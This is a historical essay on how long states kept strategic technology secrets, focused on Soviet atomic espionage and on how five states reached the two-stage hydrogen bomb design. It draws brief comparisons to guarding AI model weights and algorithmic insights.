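# How long states have kept strategic technology secrets from their rivals, and what that suggests about AI

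## What a technology secret is and how to measure how long it lasts

A technology secret is knowledge of how to build something that one state or company has and tries to keep from its rivals. Armies and manufacturers have kept such secrets for centuries, but the atomic bomb changed the scale of the effort. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on the making of atomic weapons secret, no matter who produced it or where. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now hold valuable secrets too, and security researchers have begun to work out what it would take to guard them.

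All this effort rests on an assumption about how long a state or company can keep a decisive technology from a determined rival. Brow, an Air Force intelligence officer, examined that question in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017), when the Pentagon expected to spend at least $18 billion over five years on a new generation of military technology. After studying radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, he concluded that it depends, an answer he himself called "wholly unsatisfying".

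Measuring how long a technology secret lasted is difficult partly because the terms are ambiguous. A technology usually involves several secrets, some much easier to keep than others, and "how long it lasted" can mean at least three different lengths of time.

### What there is to keep secret

The most basic technology secret is that something works at all. *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, a short 1962 memoir by Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official American account of the bomb project, lists what scientists everywhere knew by 1940. They knew that neutrons split uranium, that the process might run away explosively, and in principle how to separate the kind of uranium that splits most readily. They did not know whether anyone could use this to build a practical weapon. Hiroshima, which Smyth called "the great disclosure", showed that it was possible. Before 1945, as Shapin notes,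 many Allied and German scientists thought a bomb impossible, or too great a drain on a country at war. Hiroshima helped the Soviet Union a great deal, because nobody in Moscow had to argue any longer that a bomb was practical.

Using a technology reveals that it is feasible, so Brow pays close attention to what he calls the demonstration point, after which every rival knows this. Until then, a state can keep the technology's feasibility secret. Brow quotes the stealth engineer Alan Brown, who held that secrecy also denies an adversary "the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

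The next kind of secret is the central idea, the principle that makes the technology possible. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, found that its simplest design would not work with plutonium, so it used a surrounding explosion to compress the plutonium instead. That idea can be stated in one sentence, but the detailed design consists of dimensions, materials and drawings, such as those in the documents on the plutonium bomb that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave to the Soviet Union.

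A production method is another kind of secret, because a state can know what to build without knowing how to make the ingredients by the ton. Smyth left major secrets out of his official account, including the nature of the diffusion barriers used in the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In November 1945, Shapin recounts, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep their "practical production methods" secret, and that passing these on would take more than scientists or diplomats sending over formulas.

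Finally, tacit knowledge is skill that people hold through practice and that documents do not fully capture. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the standard definitions, in which explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send as a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) considered it so important that they thought nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, become uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Physicists at first badly underrated the need for tacit knowledge. The Independent reported MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advising Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los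 Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

A rival that has the papers but not the people may still struggle to build a technology. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, gives two examples. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge. Their first two tests fizzled, one so weakly that the tower holding the device stayed up. Missing tacit knowledge may not be the only reason, because, as Dennis says, the designers were trying new materials and techniques, and novel designs fail more often whoever builds them. The cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, is a clearer example. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, yet other laboratories often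 could not build one without a Berkeley student on the staff. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work.

Tacit knowledge also tends to stop being tacit. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will make a weapons programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop it.

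### What an AI company has to keep secret

Asking the same question about AI requires a few terms. *Compute* means the chips and processing time needed to train or run AI models. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a rival learn from a product without seeing its weights.

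*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes weights from insights by what a thief could do with each. A thief with the weights and the chips to run them has a working model at once. An insight yields no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Such gains add up quickly. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

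The older distinctions also apply to AI, though one piece of knowledge can fall under several of them. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal document and as know-how in its developers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief could copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk.

### Three ways to measure how long a secret lasted

People who disagree about whether secrecy "worked" are often measuring different things.

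- **Time to leak** is the time between the creation of a secret and the rival's first possession of its substance.
- **Lead** is the time between the first working version of a technology in one state and a comparable working version in the rival state.
- **Time saved** is how much later the rival would have succeeded without the stolen information. It is always an estimate.

An invented case shows how far apart these can fall. Country A develops a new engine, and Country B wants one.

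| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A finishes the design and runs the first engine |
| 1 | A draughtsman at A's factory sells the drawings to B |
| 8 | B runs a comparable engine |
| 10 | B would have had its engine by now without the drawings, on the best available guess |

The time to leak is one year, the lead is eight years, and the time saved is two years. A's security looks very poor judged by the time to leak, but rather good judged by the lead. B's own engineers would have succeeded in year 10 without the leak, so stopping the draughtsman would have extended A's lead by only two years.

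From year 1 to year 8, B worked on *absorption*, which means turning stolen information into a working product. Absorption needs people, tools, materials and industry, and it can take up most of a lead. The Soviet Union had the plans for the American plutonium bomb but still had to build an entire nuclear industry, which by Dennis's count took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Pakistan had even more help if news reports are right that China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift barely sped up the Pakistani programme, whose engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

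Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, go further and argue that absorbing a rival's technology has become harder as weapons have grown more complex. Imperial Germany could match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, while China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. In their view, imitation no longer saves time or money. Their argument is about machines with enormous numbers of parts, and it does not obviously apply to something a rival can copy as a file.

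Real cases are harder to measure than the invented one. A secret can leak before the lead begins, as happened when Soviet spies reported from the Manhattan Project before it had a working bomb. Deciding what counts as "comparable" also takes judgement, since a rival's first version may be cruder or exist only as a prototype. And a rival can use a countermeasure to remove a military advantage without ending the technological lead. Brow dates the end of America's universal advantage in stealth to 2002 because of Chinese and Russian defences, not because of any foreign stealth aircraft. Measured by when a rival had its own working version, the American lead continued past that date.

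### How a lead ends

The classic route is the *insider*, someone with authorised access who passes secrets on, as Fuchs did. The usual defence is *compartmentalisation*, giving each person only the part of a secret that their work requires. But people who may not talk to each other cannot solve each other's problems. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told his military superior that technical progress depended on letting scientists speak freely across specialities, and according to Shapin he won the argument.

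Hacking doesn't require an insider, although it often depends on the same human carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who judged that even an amateur attacker could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

A rival can also buy the technology, openly or through a front company. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, though Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run it. Engineers can also take apart captured hardware, such as an aircraft that comes down in a rival's territory. They can measure every piece, but they can't learn from the object how its makers hardened the metal. Distillation is the closest equivalent in AI, since the rival studies what the product does and works backwards.

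A state gets tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it, and these recruits don't need to bring any documents. Iran appears to have brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, to teach its engineers a specialised part of weapons electronics.

Sometimes the state that owns a secret publishes information about it. Days after Hiroshima, the US government released its official account of the bomb project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946 and soon appeared in Russian. Officials reasoned that scientists in the field already knew the contents or soon would, or that other countries could build a bomb without them. According to Smyth, those in charge of secrecy also favoured a report, because an official limit on what could be disclosed would make it easier to stop people from saying more.

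The remaining route is *independent rediscovery*, in which the rival finds the same idea through its own research. Locks and background checks cannot prevent this. Smyth's example is the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States never released official information on it. That speed alone does not rule out spying. A secret can also lose its value without anyone else finding it, when something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" to cover both possibilities, and think that some AI innovations give an advantage for only weeks while others could stay uniquely valuable for years.

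If a capable rival can rediscover most secret technology, security should matter less than the people who guard secrets think. Brow comes close to that view, arguing that security lengthens an advantage only slightly. His evidence is thin because he has only three cases, and in one of them, stealth aircraft, he credits strict secrecy with guaranteeing the American advantage until the aircraft's public success in 1991.

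### What the historical record leaves out

Secrets that never came out are missing from the record, so historians can't measure how long they have lasted. There may be many of them. Shapin reports that in 2015 alone, US officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information, plus 52.8 million "derivative" decisions for new documents that repeated something already secret. Most of this material is surely unimportant. But the famous cases are mostly secrets that got out, so anyone who counts only those will tend to think secrecy is weaker than it is.

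Undetected thefts are also missing, which has the opposite effect of making secrets seem to last longer than they did, since a rival may have obtained a secret years before anyone noticed. Even a detected theft may not become public. American codebreakers had been decrypting Soviet intelligence cables in a project called Venona, but prosecutors could not use this evidence in the Rosenberg spy trial without exposing the codebreaking. The date a leak became public may therefore be a poor guide to when it happened.

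A more basic problem with time saved is that it depends on a history that did not happen, such as the 1940s without Fuchs. Smyth thought it "quite impossible to estimate" how much other countries' bombs owed to American publications or to spying, and guessed that neither mattered much compared with the basic physics and the certainty that a bomb would work. He had a stake in the matter, since many important people had opposed publishing his own account, but he was right that the estimate is difficult. A historian can ask how far the rival's scientists had got before the stolen papers arrived and how long the remaining steps took elsewhere, but must still guess what the rival would have done without the papers. Perhaps it would have put more people on the problem or tried an easier design first. Two careful historians can use the same documents and reach estimates that differ by years, so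 any figure for time saved is better read as a range.

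## The atomic bomb: Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, long after the first leak to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a near copy on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted just over four years.

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was possible and might take two or three years to make, and the British government decided to build one. The report had reached Moscow by October, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The likely source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister who saw papers on the project, although Cairncross later denied it. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy, dates the first news to reach Moscow a month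 earlier. Either way, the British findings leaked within about three months, and they reached Moscow at about the same time as they reached President Roosevelt.

Moscow did not act on the report at first. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, thought the material from Cairncross and his fellow Cambridge spies was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the project, first read the British report that autumn, about a year after it arrived, and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

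| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | British physicists report that a bomb is feasible |
| September or October 1941 | Their findings reach Moscow |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders a small research project; the Manhattan Project gets top priority |
| March 1943 | Moscow learns from spies that plutonium could fuel a bomb |
| August 1944 | Klaus Fuchs arrives at Los Alamos |
| July 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb |
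| August 1945 | Hiroshima; the Smyth Report; Stalin orders a crash programme |
| October 1945 | Moscow has a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| December 1946 | The first Soviet reactor starts up |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its bomb |
| January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |

Scholars disagree about how much the Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, helped Moscow. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks it mainly confirmed what spies had already reported. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), considers it more useful, as a primer for the thousands of engineers whom Stalin drafted into the work. Both could be right, because any engineer could read the Smyth Report, but Kurchatov could show the stolen papers to almost nobody.

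The first edition of the report mentioned a problem with running reactors that the censors had meant to leave out, so they cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the cut, and realised that the problem must be important.

### Who passed what, and why

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, and he offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1941, the year he joined British atomic research. The British sent him to New York, where he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium for a bomb, and then to Los Alamos. He had almost complete access at both places. People remembered him for giving away the bomb, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, pointed out that he had also betrayed the theory behind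 gaseous diffusion, the only enrichment method that the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, still used. From Los Alamos he reported a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have found themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure, and he described the bomb that overcame it. After the war he kept reporting from Britain and passed on what he knew of early hydrogen bomb research.

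Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was working at Los Alamos at 19. In the autumn of 1944 he went to New York on leave, tracked down Soviet intelligence and volunteered. He too supplied an account of the plutonium bomb. In old age he said he had wanted a balance of power. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of this explanation because it came so late, and thinks a clever teenager's ego may have played a large part. But Hall gave much the same reason at the time. In a statement that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied from the agency's files, Hall said the Soviet Union should keep up with American progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

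Julius Rosenberg ran a ring of engineers who spied for Moscow. He recruited his brother-in-law, David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist," Greenglass said later. He made parts for the bomb's explosive system and gave the Soviets sketches and descriptions of them.

Historians confirmed only in 2019 that there was a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, an Army electrical technician in the group that developed firing circuits. Historians know more about what he could have seen than about what he passed on. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) argues that his view of the project was limited and that Fuchs had better knowledge of anything Seborer knew. The laboratory has an interest in playing down the breach, but the two men's jobs support its conclusion.

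Other spies worked far from Los Alamos. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2017), the historian describes Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whom Rosenberg had recruited earlier. McNutt helped design the Oak Ridge plants for a contractor in New York and passed plans of them to the KGB. The KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee, where he could have learned more, but he had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York and refused.

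George Koval was born in America, trained as an engineer in Moscow and came back as an agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The US Army then drafted him and, by chance, sent him to work on radiation safety at Oak Ridge. According to Ord, he passed on details of one component of the bomb, probably in 1945. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian branch of the project, wrote Moscow a general report on atomic energy and handed over small samples of uranium.

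Most of the spies were communists, several of them volunteered, and money mattered little to them. The Soviet Union was also an ally at the time, and the United States was shipping it enormous quantities of supplies under the Lend-Lease programme. According to Ord, Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the airfield used for Lend-Lease supplies.

### Ten thousand pages and a tenth of a percent

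Histories often say that the spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. Ord found the number in Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, which relies on one postwar Soviet estimate. The number is plausible, though. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) describes Arthur Adams, a GRU officer whose agent Clarence Hiskey was a chemist on the project. Adams sent about 1,000 pages in June 1944, and that August the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams to one of the Soviet programme's overseers. That is nearly half of the 10,000 pages from one officer in one summer, before Fuchs or Hall had sent anything from Los Alamos. The true total could well be higher than 10,000.

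Another common claim, that spies made up less than 0.1% of the staff, is correct, but the limit is much higher than it needs to be. By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and, because turnover was high, about 500,000 over its whole life. 0.1% would be 125 spies on the first figure and 500 on the second. Historians have identified about ten. Doubling that, to allow for code names that nobody has matched to a person, gives 0.016% of the peak workforce or 0.004% of everyone who ever worked there.

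Both percentages are tiny partly because about two-thirds of the labour was construction. At Los Alamos, which had several thousand staff, the four known spies were roughly one person in a thousand. Fuchs had also belonged to the smaller group that mattered most, the people who knew everything needed to make the bomb. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that only about 150 people in the country would know how to make it, according to a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.

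### Why Moscow wanted the same design twice

Fuchs and Hall each gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and neither knew the other was a spy. Greenglass, a machinist who didn't know that either man was spying, described some of the parts.

The overlap was valuable because a single source is hard to trust. He may exaggerate or misunderstand what he knows, or he may be a double agent passing on a design meant to fail. Beria had already suspected the Cambridge spies of being double agents. When a senior theorist and a junior physicist independently describe the same device, an honest mistake becomes unlikely, and a deception would require American counterintelligence to control both men.

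Kurchatov and his colleagues needed that reassurance. According to a story told among Soviet scientists, Beria had drawn up a list of the punishments each of them would receive if the test failed, and later used it to hand out medals. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

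### Why security failed

Security officers under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spies there.

According to Haynes, the FBI and Army counterintelligence ranked Germany as their main target, then Japan and Italy, with the Soviet Union fourth. They did well against Germany and Japan, since historians know of no agent from either country who got into the project. Groves also worried about Congress, which might have cut off the money or started an investigation if it had learned how much he was spending. After the war he told a congressional hearing that his security system had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people.

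Responsibility was also split between the Army and the FBI. The Army did not tell the FBI about the Manhattan Project, and the FBI took a couple of years to work out that it existed. Haynes describes an Army team and an FBI team that both followed a Berkeley chemist to lunch with a Soviet diplomat, and did not know about each other until they collided at the restaurant door.

The project often needed scientists too much to turn them away, even when investigators had doubts about them. Klehr and Haynes report that Hiskey's former professors described him to the Army as "an out-and-out Red". He still got a job in a project laboratory at Columbia University. The British vouched for Fuchs, and the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", in the words of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

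The project's secrecy protected Hiskey even after the Army caught him. In 1944 investigators saw him meeting Adams, and a search of Adams's hotel room turned up books on atomic theory and notes suggesting that Adams knew about the project. The Army called Hiskey up for military service and posted him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. On the way, an investigator found seven pages of top-secret notes in his luggage. The notes would have been enough for a court martial, but the Army kept the luggage and did not try him, because a trial might have drawn attention to the bomb. Adams eventually slipped out of the country. Even after the war, the FBI could not easily have prosecuted either man, since much of its evidence came from illegal searches.

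OSTI concludes that nobody could have kept out every Soviet spy, because Moscow had so many sympathisers to choose from. That seems right about spies in general but not about Fuchs, who had been a communist activist in Germany and had fled the Gestapo because of it. Oppenheimer had secured his scientists' freedom to talk across specialities, so one bad clearance at Los Alamos did far more damage than it would have in a compartmentalised factory.

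### How the codebreakers found Fuchs

The spies were safe until the Venona codebreakers began to read wartime Soviet cables. Some mentioned a source code-named REST who had worked on the bomb in New York and then at Los Alamos, a move few senior scientists had made. According to a memo by the US Army and Navy's joint codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), Fuchs was identified as REST in August 1949, the same month as the Soviet test.

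By then Fuchs was a senior scientist in the British programme. A British interrogator confronted him without revealing how he knew about the spying, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. His description of his American courier led the FBI to a chemist named Harry Gold, who had kept a map of Santa Fe at home and could not explain it. Gold admitted he had also collected papers from a soldier in Albuquerque. The soldier was Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. The KGB had broken its own rules by sending one courier to two agents at the same site. Haynes thinks there would have been no Rosenberg case without this mistake.

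Hall used a different courier, so Gold could tell the FBI nothing about him. The cables identified Hall, but he admitted nothing when FBI agents questioned him, and the government, unwilling to reveal Venona in open court, never charged him. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the decrypts.

Of the main spies, only Nunn May was discovered early, and that was because a cipher clerk defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945. The others were discovered years after their thefts. Seborer had already left for the Soviet Union when an informant identified him in 1955.

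### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which means that spying saved it roughly two to three years. American officials gave lower figures. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months, and Dean thought that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviets one to two years. The Energy Department's history gives at least 12 to 18 months.

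These figures are not fully independent, so they support each other less than they appear to. The Energy Department cites Holloway's book among its sources. In 1951 the congressional staff counted four spies, one of whom may never have spied, and did not include Hall, McNutt, Koval or Seborer. Nobody modelled in detail how the Soviet programme would have gone without the stolen papers.

There is good evidence that Soviet physicists would eventually have developed the bomb without espionage. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, independently calculated, much as the British had, that a bomb would need a small enough amount of uranium to be practical. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Only the German invasion stopped them from taking the work further.

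On other questions, Soviet scientists were stuck until the spies helped. They had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 they learned from the spies that the Americans and British were working on reactors without it, went back to the problem and solved it almost immediately. The spies also reported that such reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb. Rhodes bases his own estimate of two years mainly on this, because without spies Moscow would not have learned about plutonium until August 1945. But the head start was worth less because the Soviet programme was tiny in those two years. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and as late as May its leaders were asking for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory.

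Haynes argues instead that the spies let Moscow skip the Americans' failed approaches and build the bomb with a fraction of the money, time and manpower. Holloway's findings are hard to reconcile with this. Stalin's engineers, like Groves's, pursued every route at once, and Soviet figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the programme. Around half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, which the Americans could buy from the Belgian Congo, and by 1951 the programme had grown well beyond its first bomb. Even so, the remaining workforce of roughly 300,000 was more than twice the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

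Gordin doubts that the stolen data saved the Soviet Union any time. Soviet scientists distrusted it and rechecked everything, which in his view may have taken as long as doing the work from scratch. Soviet secrecy also added work. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so they had to derive results he already had. Some of them, unaware of the stolen data, admired his scientific intuition. Gordin grants, however, that the stolen papers "surely saved much uncertainty".

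His scepticism is a useful corrective, but it probably goes too far. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, and a team that knows an answer exists will not give up halfway. A programme that trusts its design can also start building factories for it sooner.

The better reason to doubt the larger estimates of how much time the spies saved is that the Soviet programme was short of uranium. A stolen design saves time only if the lack of a design is what is holding the programme up. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get the ore. That spring, Khariton and another physicist had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said the find saved a year in building the first reactor. If he was right, it saved as much time as some historians credit to all the spies together. The programme then had to build a plutonium plant, and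 the plant's first reactor had to shut down for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the first test was in 1949.

American spending shows a similar pattern. Los Alamos, where four of the spies worked, received 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Oak Ridge and the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, received 80%. Spending understates the value of scarce ideas, as Ord says. But most of the work was in making the fissile material, and Wellerstein notes that the Soviet Union had to work out most of that for itself.

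The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, which does support Holloway's estimate. If its scientists had not trusted the plutonium design, they would probably have waited for that uranium and used it in a simpler bomb, in about the year Holloway gives. They might also have solved the plutonium design on their own while the reactors were being built. One to two years seems the most reasonable range for the time espionage saved, with three years possible and zero unlikely.

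A year or two could still matter a great deal. Haynes says that when Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, he listed the Soviet bomb among his reasons, along with the communist victory in China and an American speech that had left South Korea outside the area the United States promised to defend.

### What American intelligence expected

The 1949 test shocked Washington partly because the CIA had expected it later, so the shock is a poor measure of what the spies had achieved. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts. In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. With further study, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate, and by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even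 "remotely possible". The analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. British intelligence came closer, expecting a bomb by January 1951.

The analysts had used the American project as their yardstick, and Steury says they made too little allowance for espionage, published information, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. But their biggest mistake was to rely on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little uranium. In 1946 and 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making huge quantities of very pure calcium, which had no plausible use at that scale except in producing uranium metal. The CIA calculated that this was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but it trusted the surveys and concluded that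 the Soviet Union could not have that much ore.

The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, adds that the analysts were so absorbed in Soviet intentions that they treated the bomb as a side issue. By July 1949 they had better information. A State Department note that month reported that most of the Soviet Union's uranium was coming from mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia, but it still gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for the first Soviet bomb.

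## The hydrogen bomb: one idea reached by five states

In January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered American scientists to develop a hydrogen bomb, but nobody knew how to build one. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The physicist Edward Teller had favoured a design called the Super since the war, but by the end of 1950 his colleagues' calculations had shown that it would not work.

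In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an approach that did work, the two-stage principle. It is the basis of all modern hydrogen bombs and puts almost no upper limit on their power. The first device to use it, code-named Mike, exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with about 700 times the energy of the first atomic bomb.

The secret was so compact that John Wheeler, a physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, once summarised it in five short sentences. Wellerstein found the summary in the FBI's files (*John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, 2019).

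### When each state tested a two-stage bomb

| State | First atomic test | First two-stage test | American lead | Time from atomic to two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | – | 7.3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.0 years | 5.1 years |
| China | October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 years | 2.7 years |
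| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 years | 8.5 years |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Sloika, a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Time still gave 1953 as the Soviet date when it reported the French test in 1968. Counting Sloika would cut the American lead to nine months, but it had only one stage, and its designers struggled to make it much more powerful.

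Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, think American experts have been too dismissive of the Sloika, which was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and small enough for an aircraft to carry. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos after the war, did not object to the label: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" For the two-stage idea, however, the relevant date is 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb.

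Mike is also an awkward starting point, because it was an experiment that needed about 80 tons of refrigeration equipment. The Soviet Union dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in 1955, and the United States first did so in 1956.

Britain's date is also open to argument. The British government presented the bombs it tested in spring 1957 as hydrogen bombs, but according to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books, one of them was very probably a large atomic bomb. The table therefore uses the November 1957 test, Britain's first full success.

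### What Fuchs could have given away

Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before Teller and Ulam had their idea. He knew mostly about the Super, an earlier hydrogen bomb design.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, thought this knowledge was worse than useless. He wrote a secret history in 1952, part of which Hirsch and Mathews later obtained (*The H-Bomb*, 1990). In it he concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. If the Russians had followed it, he wrote, "we can only be happy because they would have wasted a lot of effort".

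Teller disagreed, pointing out that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked on a 1946 design that included an early version of one part of the two-stage idea. Teller and Bethe both had a political stake in the answer. Teller's account implied that Robert Oppenheimer and other opponents of a crash programme might have wasted an American lead, while Bethe's implied that they had been right to doubt the Super.

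The Fuchs–von Neumann design did reach Moscow. De Geer recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018) that a retired Soviet intelligence officer, speaking at a conference in 1996, described collecting it from Fuchs in London in March 1948 and showed sketches from it. But Soviet physicists made little use of it. Goncharov, who had worked on the 1955 bomb, explains in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that they preferred what looked like a simpler method, kept Fuchs's version as a backup and never analysed it. The Soviets had part of the secret for six years before any of them saw what it could be used for, and the Americans had taken almost as long with their own copy.

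Bethe's prediction of wasted effort partly came true. The Soviet Union did not give up its own version of the Super, called the Tube, until December 1953, three years after the Americans had lost faith in theirs. But the stolen papers also helped start the Soviet programme, since the government ordered its first organised studies after Fuchs's 1948 delivery.

### How Soviet physicists found the idea

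Goncharov describes a discovery made in several steps. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the Sloika, had suggested the general idea of a two-stage bomb in 1949, but nobody knew how to make it work. In January 1954 Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich sketched such a bomb in a memo that still lacked the crucial idea.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a very powerful bomb, code-named Bravo. Soviet physicists took it as proof that the Americans had found an effective method, and they already knew that neither the Tube nor a bigger Sloika would do. "The only thing left was a two-stage scheme," Goncharov writes. He dates the discovery of that scheme's missing piece to March and April.

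Almost no documents exist for those weeks. *Sakharov's third idea* (2012), a blog post, quotes a Scientific American article that found only three fragments of oral history. The participants never settled who thought of the idea first, so other explanations remain possible.

One possible explanation is that a second spy gave the Soviets the idea. Thomas Reed, a former bomb designer, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, argued this in their book *The Nuclear Express*. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), they suspected an American scientist who had since died, but did not name him or her. Stillman had taken his suspicions to the FBI in the 1990s, and nothing came of it. David Holloway agreed that exactly how the Soviet physicists hit on the idea "remains unclear". A reviewer for the American Physical Society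 called the book "riddled with factual errors".

Wellerstein and Geist argue that Soviet documents contradict the spy theory. Even after finding their own two-stage design, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle. The security services also never claimed credit for the design, though they would have been glad to take it away from Sakharov after he became a famous dissident.

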